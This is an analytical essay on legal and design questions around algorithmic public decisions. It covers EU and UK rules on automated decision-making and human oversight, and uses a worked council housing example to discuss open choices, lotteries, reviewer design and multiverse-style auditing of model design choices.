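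Uber disputes this, saying in a news report carried by Euronext that its policies include human review and let drivers challenge suspensions. It also denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says it deactivated 126 drivers across Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to *Ολλανδία*, a report by the Greek outlet Newsbeast. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* confirms that Uber has appealed and that no court has given a final judgment. The events date from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has since stopped the practices.

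More than one threshold is defensible for how low a driver's rating can fall before he loses his income. The authority fined Uber for leaving people out of the decisions and telling drivers too little, and its published findings don't address Uber's choice of threshold. Uber could keep the same threshold and satisfy Article 22 by having a competent person examine each case.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The change would make automation easier, but the article would still apply only to decisions made without human involvement.

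The United Kingdom has already gone further. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Organisations can automate most significant decisions without satisfying one of the old exceptions, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. People can still demand information, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026 (Samiul Huq, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, 2026). Ministers can also make regulations that define when human involvement is meaningful, so they could decide whether an officer's quick look at A's file is enough.

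### When the use is risky

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to the harm they could do. From 2 December 2027, its duties will apply to a list of high-risk uses that includes hiring, credit scoring and deciding who qualifies for essential public services. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
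- stay alert to automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or other bodily features, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

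Covilla points out that the Act neither prohibits automated discretion nor specifically regulates it. Article 14 lets an officer put B ahead of A, but it is much better suited to catching errors than to revealing open choices. She could do everything the article lists and still not know that the order depends on w. Risk is also a poor guide to whether a choice is open. Software that detects tumours can be high-risk even though each scan has a correct answer. Dividing a few parking permits between residents and visiting carers may be an open choice with low stakes.

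Another gap is that the Act probably doesn't cover the housing formula, because the recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Act could still cover a model that learned exactly the same weights from old files.

### When an official signs a recommendation

The table applies the three European rules to decisions that a housing office might make.

| Decision | Is it an open choice? | German section 35a | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14 |
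|---|---|---|---|---|
| A formula alone rejects someone whose income is over a legal limit | No | Allows it if a legal provision does | Applies | Probably doesn't apply |
| A formula alone gives the flat to A | Yes | Forbids it if the council has discretion | Applies | Probably doesn't apply |
| An officer studies both files, then follows the formula | Yes | Doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply |
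| An officer studies both files, then follows a trained model | Yes | Doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply | Applies from December 2027 |

When the officer follows the formula, B's household may have no protection under these rules, even though the choice is as open as when the formula decides alone. B would then have to rely on ordinary public law. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer see the same danger in Germany, where decision support is far more common than full automation and officials may stop using the discretion the law gives them.

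Samiul Huq finds one possible protection in *Tameside*, a case about grammar schools. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. But he should have asked whether it was unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether the selection procedure was satisfactory. He also hadn't found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

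Samiul Huq argues that if an AI recommendation materially influences a decision, the authority's duty to inquire should cover whether the system is suitable and reliable, and that the authority should find out more the more it relies on the system. But courts leave authorities a lot of room. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the High Court held that it would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where important rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because once an authority relies heavily on a system, information about that system becomes central to a rational decision.

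Questions about reliability won't expose an open choice on their own, because the housing formula adds up the scores correctly at any value of w. Lord Diplock's first question may be more useful to B, because an officer who asks only whether the program works properly hasn't asked whether the council's priorities favour A. B's household could also cite *Balajigari* (2019), in which the Court of Appeal confirmed that wide discretion makes it more important to have the relevant information. It could argue that the officer needed to know that A's lead disappears below w = 5/9. This argument goes further than Samiul Huq's. It would probably fail if councillors had openly adopted w = 0.6 and left officers to apply it, but would be stronger if a supplier had set the weight and nobody at the council knew.

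Reviewing the result for reasonableness helps even less. A sensible council could house either A or B, so a court would uphold either choice without having to find out why the council made it. Courts that examine the reasoning can do more. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada required a coherent chain of analysis that justifies the decision in light of the facts and the law. Under that standard, a letter telling B only that the system ranked A first would be easier to challenge than one explaining why the council puts need before waiting time.

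### Rules that are too rigid and discretion that is too wide

Courts have objected to schemes that left no room for individual circumstances and to schemes that gave officials too much freedom. South Africa's government used software to decide who could get a monthly relief grant for people with almost no income, checking applicants' details against official databases and bank records. People could apply only online. Anyone with more than 624 rand a month didn't qualify, and money from a relative or a loan could count towards that limit. Applicants could not submit new evidence on appeal. In *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the High Court in Pretoria ruled against these restrictions, and the government sought leave to appeal.

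The limit of 624 rand was a policy choice, and a government has to set a limit somewhere. The automation was so rigid because an applicant whose sister had lent her money for rent could not explain the loan to anyone. Someone with the authority to consider her explanation could have corrected the decision without reopening the limit for everyone else.

The Court of Appeal in London faced the opposite problem in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Police were scanning faces in public places and comparing them with a watchlist. The court found that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. In *Thompson and Carlo* (2026), the director of a privacy group and a man whom the technology had misidentified argued that the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy had a similar fault.

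In *Bridges*, it wasn't enough that officers made the choices. Nobody had set adequate limits in advance, so people who walked past the cameras couldn't have predicted what the officers would choose. For a housing office, the South African ruling supports having someone who can hear about B's neighbour, while *Bridges* suggests that officers shouldn't each choose their own w. Newham's date rule, with its exception for special cases, came close to meeting both concerns.

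## Designing who settles the open choice

If a council wants someone to hear about B's neighbour but doesn't want each officer to choose her own w, it must decide which lettings the program can settle, which ones a person should look at, and what to do when that person finds no reason to choose one household over another.

### A second flat and a fourth applicant

Suppose the office now has two flats to let and a new applicant, D, who scores 7 for need and 7 for waiting. (This D replaces the earlier one, who had no need.) The councillors can't agree on a single weight, but they agree that w should be between 0.4 and 0.6.

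| Applicant | Need | Waiting | Score at w = 0.4 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

D scores 7 at every weight. B would overtake D only if w were below 1/3, and A only if w were above 2/3, so D ranks first and C last throughout the agreed range. Second place passes from B to A at w = 5/9, as before. The program can therefore give D a flat and rule out C, and only the second flat needs a judgement. If the office had only one flat, nobody would have to choose between A and B.

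The council could settle who gets the second flat in at least six ways.

| Way of settling it | Who gets the second flat | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Councillors fix w at 0.5 | B, by 6.5 to 6.0 | The same trade-off coming up again and again |
| An officer decides each open case | A or B, depending on the officer | Files that may leave out something important |
| Five formulas with different weights vote | B, by four votes to one | Chance differences between models, more than differences in values |
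| The council draws lots | A or B, at published odds | Competing claims that are equal, or that nobody can rank |
| The affected person gets the benefit of the doubt | Unclear, because A and B are both affected | Burdens that fall on one person |
| The affected person chooses | Unclear, because each would choose itself | Options that differ mainly for that person |

### A published weight or an officer's decision

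If councillors debate a weight, vote on it and publish their reasons, the program can apply it to everyone, and the household that loses knows whom to question. This suits reasonable disagreement about values when the same trade-off comes up every week. The main difficulty is political, because councillors have to say openly how much a long wait counts relative to severe need. They also need to see how different weights would change the real list before they vote.

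A published weight can fail without anyone noticing. Councillors may adopt a supplier's figure without asking for alternatives, or leave it in place for years while the list changes. A single weight also settles very close cases as firmly as clear ones. For example, at w = 0.55, B gets the flat with a score of 6.35 to 6.3.

An officer who decides each open case can notice what the form leaves out, but her review takes time, and another officer might decide differently. Her decisions may also change the policy. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, distinguish the policymaker who picks an algorithm to serve public goals from the caseworkers who make the final decision about each person. They prove that even if caseworkers are allowed to change only a small, fixed share of the algorithm's recommendations, a policymaker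 who ignores how caseworkers will use that freedom can pick the wrong algorithm.

Tschiatschek and colleagues ran their experiment without caseworkers. They trained models to predict whether house prices in 506 Boston records were above or below the median, and penalised predictions that depended on the share of Black residents or on the property tax rate. Quite different weights for these two penalties gave the same decisions in at least 99 per cent of cases. They conclude that reviewers who change only 1 per cent of decisions can largely determine which values the system serves. But the result could equally mean that the weights made little difference in this dataset, where 1 per cent is about five records. It does show that a council can't tell from a low override rate whether its officers are following its priorities.

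### Votes and abstentions

Several models can decide by majority vote. For a factual question, such as a household's risk of homelessness, a vote makes the result depend less on which training sample the developers used. Several models cost more to build and maintain than one. A vote also can't correct a mistake that most of the models share, and the Catalan models tended to be wrong about the same people.

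Voting is less useful when the disagreement is about values. Suppose the office runs five formulas, with w at 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and B wins under the first four and A under the last. The order of any two households changes at most once as w rises, so the majority result always matches that of the middle formula. The vote is therefore equivalent to setting w at 0.50, except that no councillor has to defend that number.

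A system can also abstain, giving no answer when the models disagree. This reveals the disagreement, which a vote would hide, but someone else then has to decide. If the Catalan prisons had abstained whenever the 78 models weren't unanimous, staff would have had to decide roughly 30 per cent of cases without a rating. An office without enough staff will leave people waiting, which for a household in bad housing amounts to a refusal. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) points out that predictions can vary more for people who are under-represented in the training data. Those people could therefore wait longest.

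### Drawing lots

Jain and colleagues think organisations should often use lotteries when there isn't enough of something to go round. They start from John Broome's account of fairness, in which a person has a claim to something if fairness requires that she get it. A claim can rest on need, merit or desert. When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, simply giving it to one of them overrides the other's claim, whereas a lottery gives both a chance. Broome calls that chance a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. He also finds it implausible that equal claims should bring equal chances while a slightly weaker claim brings none. This leads to two conditions:

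1. People with stronger claims should have a better chance.
2. People with weaker claims should still have some chance.

The simplest lottery that meets both conditions gives each person a chance in proportion to the strength of their claim:

chance of being drawn = own claim / sum of everyone's claims

The scores at w = 0.5 add up to 22.5. If they measured the applicants' claims, the chances of winning the first flat would be 31 per cent for D, 29 per cent for B, 27 per cent for A and 13 per cent for C. C's chance is hard to accept, because C loses to the other three at every agreed weight. The philosopher Brad Hooker raised this kind of objection to Broome. If one patient needs a medicine to stay alive and another needs it to save a finger, it would be very unfair for the second patient to win it in a lottery.

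Jain and colleagues propose a partial lottery, in which people with the strongest claims win outright, those with the weakest get nothing, and a draw decides among the rest. One version uses disagreement between models to decide who enters the draw. Anyone every model selects gets a place, and a draw fills the remaining places, with each person's chance depending on how many models selected them.

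The housing office could do the same with weights instead of models. D would get a flat outright. B comes second over 78 per cent of the agreed range, so B would have a 78 per cent chance of the second flat and A a 22 per cent chance. The accidental lottery created by officers' different views of w has the same odds, but the council would now publish them. The odds depend on where the range ends, though. If the councillors had agreed on 0.5 to 0.6, B's chance would fall to 56 per cent, even though neither household had changed. An even draw would be easier to explain, and it wouldn't treat a range of weights as a measure of the strength of each claim.

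Lotteries may reduce accuracy only slightly. Jain and colleagues used Swiss records from 2003 on 78,294 people who had received no help finding work. They imagined a support scheme with places for a quarter of them, meant for people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. When the people with the highest predicted risk got every place, 63.3 per cent of places went to people who did stay unemployed that long. Awarding half the places outright and drawing lots for the rest among people near the cut-off lowered that figure by only 0.8 percentage points. With one type of model, a draw based on disagreement between 11 retrained versions decided about a third of the places, and the figure fell only from 64.3 to 64.1 per cent. Losses would be this small if the models could barely distinguish between the people in the draw.

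A lottery also makes it unlikely that the same household will lose every time. With w fixed at 0.5, a household like A would lose to one like B every week. In an even draw, its chance of losing five times in a row would be 1 in 32. Jain and colleagues stress this advantage for cases where many employers use the same hiring software, but it also applies to one council over time.

They exclude criminal justice, because defendants aren't competing for a limited number of acquittals. They also don't accept inconsistent human decisions as a substitute for a lottery, because social bias can make those decisions fall hardest on the same groups. A housing lottery would need legal authority, and someone would still have to read the files first, because a random draw can't take account of B's neighbour.

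The council could fully explain the procedure to the losing household, including the agreed range and the odds, but could not give a reason why the other household won. That is honest if the council has no such reason, but less so if most councillors thought need should come first and used the draw to avoid saying so.

### Favouring the affected person, or letting them choose

Giving someone the benefit of the doubt works best when the state is deciding whether to burden one person who isn't competing with anyone else. Singh and Castillo's proposal to use each prisoner's lowest score takes this approach. Amsterdam could likewise have declined to investigate any welfare applicant about whom equally good models disagreed. As in Catalonia, this approach leads to more mistakes of the opposite kind.

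In the housing case, the council can't resolve a doubt in A's favour without resolving it against B. It could try to be generous to both by scoring each household at the agreed weight that gives it the highest score. B would then win 6.8 to 6.6. But if the range of agreed weights extended to 0.65, A would score 6.9 and win. The result would depend on where the range ends, which the councillors may have settled by splitting the difference.

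When the options differ mainly in how well they suit the person affected, that person can choose. If one flat is larger and the other is closer to a school, D can judge better than an officer which would suit her family. Newham's applicants already had some choice, since they bid for particular properties. People need time and information to choose well, and the choice means little if turning down a flat sends them to the bottom of the list.

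A and B can't settle who gets the second flat this way, but D's choice may help. Suppose D takes the ground-floor flat, and the other is up three flights of stairs that A's child can't climb. That flat is no use to A, so B can have it without anyone weighing need against waiting time.

### Finding the open cases

The EDPS warned in its 2025 report that an automated system won't pass unusual cases to a person unless someone builds a mechanism for it, though people often assume it will. Its example is a welfare system that should alert staff when income records conflict with what a person declared. The EDPS also wants systems to show confidence scores. These measures help with doubtful facts, but they would not flag the choice between A and B, because at w = 0.6 the formula ranks A ahead without any uncertainty.

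The housing office could find open cases like this:

1. Councillors adopt a range for w and publish their reasons.
2. The program finds every crossing point inside the range and ranks the applicants on each side of it. The order can't change anywhere else.
3. Households that win a flat in every ranking get one, and households that win in none don't.
4. The program refers the others to an officer, together with the flats that remain.

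With the present four applicants, the only crossing point inside the range is 5/9, so there are two rankings, which differ only in the order of A and B. A program that checks only who wins at the two ends of the range can miss other winners in between. If there were only one flat and the range ran from 0 to 1, for example, B would win it at one end and A at the other, but D would win it between 1/3 and 2/3.

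The officer should still check the facts first. If A's need score should have been 8, the crossing point moves to 0.625, outside the agreed range, so B gets the second flat and the officer has no choice to make.

Detection is harder if the office uses a learned model with no visible w. Developers would have to build several versions that reflect different defensible design choices, such as predicting homelessness or predicting illness caused by bad housing, and refer the cases where the versions disagree. That costs more, and it finds only disagreements that arise from the design choices the developers thought to include.

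### What the reviewer sees, and when

For the second flat, the officer could see a screen like this.

| | House A | House B |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason | Greater need (9 against 5) | Longer wait (8 against 3) |
| Consequence for the other household | B, who has already waited longer, waits for another flat | A's family stays in a damp home until another flat comes up |
| Weights that support it | Above 0.56 | Below 0.56 |
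| Fact to check first | Is A's need score really 9? At 8, B wins throughout the range | Would the move stop B from caring for the neighbour? |

The layout can favour one household. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch Data Protection Authority's draft tool for organisations that design human review, warns that people tend to anchor on whatever they see first. A red risk score can suggest fraud before anyone has established it. If staff start at the top of a list sorted alphabetically by place, people in Amsterdam may face more investigations than people in Zoetermeer. The housing program should therefore randomise which household appears on the left and preselect neither. The authority also notes that a yes-or-no screen can prevent staff from finding the tailored solution they might have found before the software arrived. The officer needs a way to ask for more information or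 to treat the file as a special case.

Both regulators suggest having reviewers sometimes decide before they see the system's answer. The EDPS gives the example of radiologists who read a scan first, and the Dutch authority calls the method "cognitive forcing". When there is a correct answer, comparing the reviewer's first judgement with her final one can reveal automation bias. The drawback in an open choice is that an officer who sees only the files may fall back on her own view of how much waiting should count.

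A compromise would be to show her both files and the council's reasons for its range, but no scores. She would record a provisional choice and a reason. The screen would then show the crossing point and some similar past cases, and she could change her mind if she explained why. No experiment described by either regulator tests this sequence on open choices, so an office should try it before relying on it.

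### Time, authority and reasons

Choosing between defensible options takes longer than checking a label. The EDPS compares confirming that a photograph shows someone driving with judging whether it shows a traffic offence. Its 2026 checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during review, and rest periods after demanding decisions. The Dutch authority doesn't set a standard review time, because the time needed depends on the decision, but it warns against daily targets that push staff to hurry.

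Reviewers may also be afraid to use their formal authority. Polish employment offices used a program that sorted jobseekers into three groups, each entitled to different help. Staff could change the result, but the Dutch authority reports that their handbook said the system recorded every change. One trainer warned that the ministry would check and that employees would "have to explain themselves". Staff rarely changed a result. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or banned changes.

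Yet the EDPS checklist asks organisations to record and analyse every override, and they can't learn from decisions they don't record. The housing office can avoid the Polish problem by asking for a short reason in every open case, whichever household the officer chooses. Choosing household A then takes no more effort or courage than choosing household B. The Dutch authority adds that organisations shouldn't punish reviewers for honest mistakes but should still check the quality of the reviewers' work.

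The officer's authority also needs limits. She may choose either household if some weight in the agreed range supports it, but she may not give A the flat on the grounds that she would set w at 0.9. If she finds that B cares for a neighbour, she can use the rule for special cases to depart from the formula's ranking and record the new fact. The council can then see which decisions added information and which weighed the same information differently.

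### Keeping reviewers consistent

For important decisions, the EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks the first. The two can work in sequence or decide without seeing each other's answers. Deciding separately suits open choices better, because an officer who sees a colleague's defensible answer has little reason to change it.

Officers deciding separately will often reach conflicting decisions even if nobody makes a mistake. If their views of w are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, two officers chosen at random will disagree about A and B 35 per cent of the time (2 × 0.78 × 0.22). Under the EDPS checklist, organisations should record such disagreements and have a documented tie-breaker, with senior managers stepping in where necessary. For an open choice, this could let a manager decide by personal weighting. An even draw, or a reserve weight that councillors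 have published in advance, would be better. The office also shouldn't set a target for agreement, since officers could meet it by guessing what their colleagues usually choose.

Reviewers may undermine a policy even when each tries to follow it. Tschiatschek and colleagues argue that if the goal concerns the whole population, such as equal treatment across a city, caseworkers who each pursue it in their own district may not achieve it overall. The argument is logically sound, but their simulation adds little support. Local decisions did worse than decisions optimised for everyone together on one fairness measure, but better on the other and on accuracy. The fairness differences were small compared with the uncertainty. The researchers propose showing caseworkers continuously updated statistics on everyone's decisions, which is easy enough to be worth trying.

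The housing office can also compare the weights that officers' choices imply. If an officer picks B over A on the formula's two criteria alone, she is treating w as below 0.56. If her choice in another case the following week makes sense only with w above 0.58, no single weight fits both decisions, and she should either point to a relevant difference or reconsider. Councillors can review such cases once a year. If they narrowed the range to between 0.4 and 0.5, households like B would win without a referral.

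### What the European guidance leaves out

The regulators' advice on time, authority and presentation also applies well to open choices, but they wrote most of it with mistakes in mind. In one point about training, the 2025 EDPS report discusses tasks that lack a "clear ground truth", such as those involving music recommendations or toxic language. It says operators need criteria for judging whether a decision is good, but not who should write the criteria or how an operator would discover that another result was equally defensible. The 2026 checklist has no item on such cases.

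The Dutch authority comes closer. It recognises that developers make choices when they turn policy into code, and it wants training to cover which fairness measures they chose and which groups the system may flag more often as a result. But it describes human discretion mainly as attention to individual circumstances, or as insight hard to put into words. Its example is an interviewer who doubts a candidate's leadership but loses confidence because an algorithm scored the candidate's letter 9. A reviewer could answer every question in the draft without learning that a different choice of weights would have changed the result. The draft dates from March 2025 and the final guidance from July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the final version also has four parts and lists override rates among the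 things to monitor.

The draft also says that training shouldn't encourage reviewers to adjust decisions to suit organisational interests, such as keeping customers. This is good advice when an insurer wants to pay fewer claims, but council officers are supposed to follow their council's published priorities, which also come from the organisation. The guidance would be more useful if it distinguished an organisation's own interests from the values it has authority to apply.

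### Whether referral only moves the problem

Referring open choices to people could simply overwhelm them. How many cases the housing office refers depends on the width of the range. For two applicants of whom one has greater need and the other has waited longer:

crossing point = lead in waiting / (lead in need + lead in waiting)

With a range of 0.4 to 0.6, a pair is open if one applicant's lead in waiting is between two-thirds and one and a half times the other's lead in need. For A and B the ratio is 5 to 4, so their pair is open. If need and waiting scores were unrelated and spread evenly from 0 to 10, about 13 per cent of random pairs would be open, or about 7 per cent with a range of 0.45 to 0.55. The share would be higher among applicants competing for the last flat, because their total scores are close. The office can estimate how many referrals to expect by running the rule on last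 year's lettings.

If too many files are referred, officers could check them only for factual errors and unforeseen circumstances, and leave the rest to a draw or a reserve weight. The office should also count referrals separately from corrections, so that nobody mistakes them for the frequent interventions that the EDPS treats as a sign of bad design.

The other objection is that the hidden choice has just moved into the referral rule. This is partly true. A councillor who would set w at 0.7 would put A ahead of D, by 7.2 to 7. D still gets one of the two flats at her weight, but if there were only one flat, the program would give it to D without asking anyone, settling what she considers an open choice. The range also doesn't address other choices, such as how assessors score need or why the formula ignores the number of children.

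Still, a range is easier to agree on than a single weight, because councillors who favour 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 can all vote for the same range. Everyone can see the range and object to it, which isn't true of a weight hidden in a program. The council can also publish how much each result depends on the range. D gets one of the two flats at every weight from 0 to 1, so the range doesn't affect that result. If there were only one flat, D would get it at any weight between 1/3 and 2/3, and a critic would have to defend a weight outside those limits to argue that A or B should have had it.

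## Auditing when there is no single correct answer

When a council publishes its range of weights, people can challenge part of its ranking, but an outside auditor still has to check the rest of the system. Auditors usually measure accuracy. For the model that flags households for urgent rehousing, the auditor could count how many flagged households went on to lose their homes. That would reveal a model that doesn't work, but not a questionable choice of what it should predict.

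Where several options are defensible, she needs to ask four other questions about every choice that affected the result:

- Was the option within the defensible range?
- Did someone with authority over the matter choose it?
- Did that person give a reason?
- Did the office apply the choice in the same way to everyone?

A choice can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a threshold of 0.35 may be defensible even though a supplier set it without anyone at the council knowing.

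### Auditing against stated principles

The closest established method is ethics-based auditing. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a structured process for checking whether the past or present behaviour of a person, organisation or system is consistent with relevant principles or norms. It deals with questions that remain once a system complies with the law. Auditors can examine the rationale for decisions (a functionality audit), read the source code (a code audit) or measure the effects on people (an impact audit). Mökander and colleagues recommend combining these, partly because most serious failures come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors.

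The organisation adopts its principles before the audit, either its own or a published set such as the OECD's, and the auditor checks whether it has kept to them. The audit can then start without agreement on which moral principles are right, but it is only as demanding as the principles adopted. A council committed only to "fairness" could flag the same share of every ethnic group, or miss the same share of those in need in each group, and pass either way. Mökander and colleagues also warn of "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks principles from different sources to justify what it already does. The council therefore has to adopt principles that it could fail to meet, such as a range for w, before the auditor sees any results.

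In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander and Axente (2021) explain that the auditor may work for the organisation but must be independent of its normal chain of command. They also argue that audits should aim for resolutions that are "publicly defensible", even if imperfect. That aim is realistic when several options are reasonable, but the auditor still has to work out which choices the organisation must defend.

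### A register of design choices

The first step is to list the choices in a register that records, for each one, the option adopted, the alternatives rejected, the reason and the person responsible. Part of the register for the rehousing model might look like this.

| Choice | Adopted | Rejected | Reason | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Homelessness within a year | Illness caused by bad housing | The council has legal duties to homeless households | Councillors, by vote |
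| Threshold | 0.35 | 0.2 and 0.5 | None recorded | The supplier |
| Training data | Everyone on the list | Only households that an officer has visited | More records | A developer |

The register is most useful if people fill it in while they build the system. Someone who writes down a reason after a complaint may defend the threshold well without recording why it was chosen. The register should also identify the exact data and random starting values, or nobody will be able to rebuild the model later, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check.

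Some choices will be missing from the developers' list because nobody noticed making them. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) distinguishes choices that developers made after considering alternatives from those they made out of habit, such as transforming an income column because that is common practice. Other choices don't look like choices, such as when a short-staffed office raises its threshold after launch to cut the number of referrals. An auditor therefore can't rely on the developers' list, and needs to read the code for default settings and ask staff what has changed since launch.

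*System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) proposes 56 criteria for audits, based on a literature review and consultation with a group of experts. The criteria cover a system's data, model, code and wider use, at each stage from development to final assurance. Its transparency requirements, drawn from earlier work, include records of design decisions. The paper contrasts modern models with a seven-question scoring sheet that prosecutors in Harris County, Texas, developed in 1978 to help decide who should stay in jail before trial. One question was whether the defendant had a telephone at home. A defence lawyer could read that question and dispute its relevance. A model with hundreds of features is harder to dispute in this way, so the lawyer needs a register that shows where people made judgements.

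### Rerunning old cases

A register shows that alternatives existed, but not whether they would have changed anyone's result. To find out, the auditor can rerun past cases under every defensible combination of choices, a method called multiverse analysis. Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced it in psychology in 2016, after many published findings had failed to replicate. They used it to show how much a result depended on how researchers had prepared their data.

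Simson and colleagues applied the method to the fairness of models that predicted whether Americans on low incomes had public health insurance. They varied nine design choices with two to five options each, which gave 61,440 versions. For each version, they measured the gap between racial groups in the share of insured people it correctly identified and in the share of uninsured people it wrongly classed as insured. The larger gap was the version's score, from 0 for no gap to 1 for the widest possible.

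The scores ranged from 0 to 1 and were only weakly related to accuracy, so an accuracy audit would have missed most of the variation. The most influential choice was how to split the records between training and testing, which few people would consider a fairness issue. This choice alone accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation, and its interaction with the threshold accounted for another 31 per cent.

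Defensible choices alone might not produce such a wide spread. Simson and colleagues deliberately included practices they consider highly questionable, such as dropping small racial groups from the training data. Their score also compared every pair of racial groups. The smallest made up about 0.01 per cent of the data, so a few people could have produced an extreme gap.

When several options are defensible, an audit also has to record each person's result under each option, because options with the same fairness score can help different households.

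*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) adapts the method to open-ended questions that people ask language models. The proposed system shows users decisions that shaped an answer and how other valid decisions would have changed it. Listing the options is harder for these questions because there are no data-processing steps to read them from.

### Twelve versions of one model

The rehousing model has two defensible targets, three defensible thresholds (0.2, 0.35 and 0.5) and two defensible sets of training data, which makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 versions. Suppose the auditor runs all of them on last year's 1,000 cases. Every version gives the same answer for 700 households, but the answer for the other 300 depends on which version is used.

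One of the 300, household E, gets these scores:

| Target | Training data | Score | At 0.2 | At 0.35 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homelessness | Everyone on the list | 0.40 | Flag | Flag | No flag |
| Homelessness | Visited households | 0.28 | Flag | No flag | No flag |
| Illness | Everyone on the list | 0.55 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Illness | Visited households | 0.18 | No flag | No flag | No flag |

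Six of the 12 versions flag E, including the one in use, which predicts homelessness from everyone's records with a threshold of 0.35. To find out which choice matters most for E, the auditor can use a method from Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*. She varies one choice while holding the others fixed, measures how much the result moves, and repeats this for every setting of the other choices:

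importance of a choice = average, over all settings of the other choices, of the spread when only that choice varies

For a yes-or-no result, the spread can be 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. The threshold changes E's answer in two of the table's four rows, so its importance is 50 per cent. Swapping the target changes the answer in two of six comparisons, or 33 per cent, and swapping the training data changes it in four of six, or 67 per cent. E's result therefore depends most on the training data, which a developer chose because it gave him more records.

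Rewolinski and colleagues developed this method because the usual shortcut can mislead. Many researchers, including Simson and colleagues in their earlier study, fit a second model that predicts the results from the choices, and then examine that model. In a small invented example, two choices each changed accuracy by five percentage points, but the direction of each change depended on the other choice. A third choice always changed accuracy by four points in the same direction. Every shortcut that Rewolinski and colleagues tried ranked the third choice first, even though the other two had larger effects. Simson and Kern helped write this criticism of their own earlier technique.

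The direct method needs versions that differ in only one choice, which may be a problem for large systems. Simson and colleagues found that a random 1 per cent of their versions was enough to identify the most important choices, though not to rank the minor ones. In a sample that small, about four in five versions would have no neighbour, meaning another sampled version that differs in a single choice. An auditor who can't run every version would do better to sample groups of neighbouring versions.

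Some of the 12 versions also answer different questions. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) warns that if analyses don't estimate the same thing, differences between their results may reflect the change of question rather than uncertainty about the answer. An auditor should look for both but report them separately. Suppose that the six versions that predict homelessness agree about 820 households. Then 180 of the 300 changeable results depend on which of those six versions the council uses, and the other 120 change only if it asks about illness instead. Someone who accepts homelessness as the target has reason to doubt only the 180.

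Options that are defensible separately may not be defensible together. For example, a council might defend a threshold of 0.2 for predicting homelessness but not for predicting illness, if missing a future illness is less bad than missing a family that loses its home. In that case, the auditor should leave out the versions that use 0.2 for illness.

### Who settled the changeable cases

Last year, officers reviewed 200 of the 1,000 files, including 80 of the 300 whose result depended on a design choice. Design choices alone settled the other 220, which nobody reviewed. Review didn't necessarily improve the decisions on the 80, because an officer who saw only one score may have just confirmed the design choice.

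The auditor starts from the version in use and changes one thing at a time. She can check the register to see who made the choice each result depended on. Not all of the 220 cases are failures of oversight, because councillors can settle cases by adopting a policy.

| What would change the result | Cases | Who made that choice |
|---|---|---|
| Only a different target | 60 | Councillors, with a reason |
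| Only a different threshold | 90 | The supplier, with no reason recorded |
| Only different training data | 30 | A developer, for convenience |
| Any of several changes, or only a combination | 40 | More than one of these |
| Total | 220 | |

The first 60 cases raise no concern about authority, even if people disagree with the target, but the next 90 do, although 0.35 is within the defensible range. The remedy is to have councillors vote on the three thresholds, with the number of households each would flag in front of them. If they choose 0.35, no results will change, but someone will be accountable for the choice. The developer's choice should also go to councillors, because it alone decided 30 cases and the register's entry, "more records", gave no indication of that.

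The auditor also has to check consistency over time. If the office raised its threshold from 0.35 to 0.5 in November because it had run out of staff, a household with a score of 0.4 would have got help in October but not in December. The council could defend that change if it had authorised and announced it. If a manager made the change quietly, two families with the same score would have received different treatment for a reason neither could discover.

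### Reading an override rate of 2 per cent

Officers changed four of the 200 results they reviewed, an override rate of 2 per cent. They may have studied every file and found 196 results they would have reached without the model. Or they may have confirmed results without reading the files, stopping only at four that a colleague had already marked as containing a mistake. The rate is the same in both cases, so an auditor cannot tell from it whether officers agreed with the results or rubber-stamped them.

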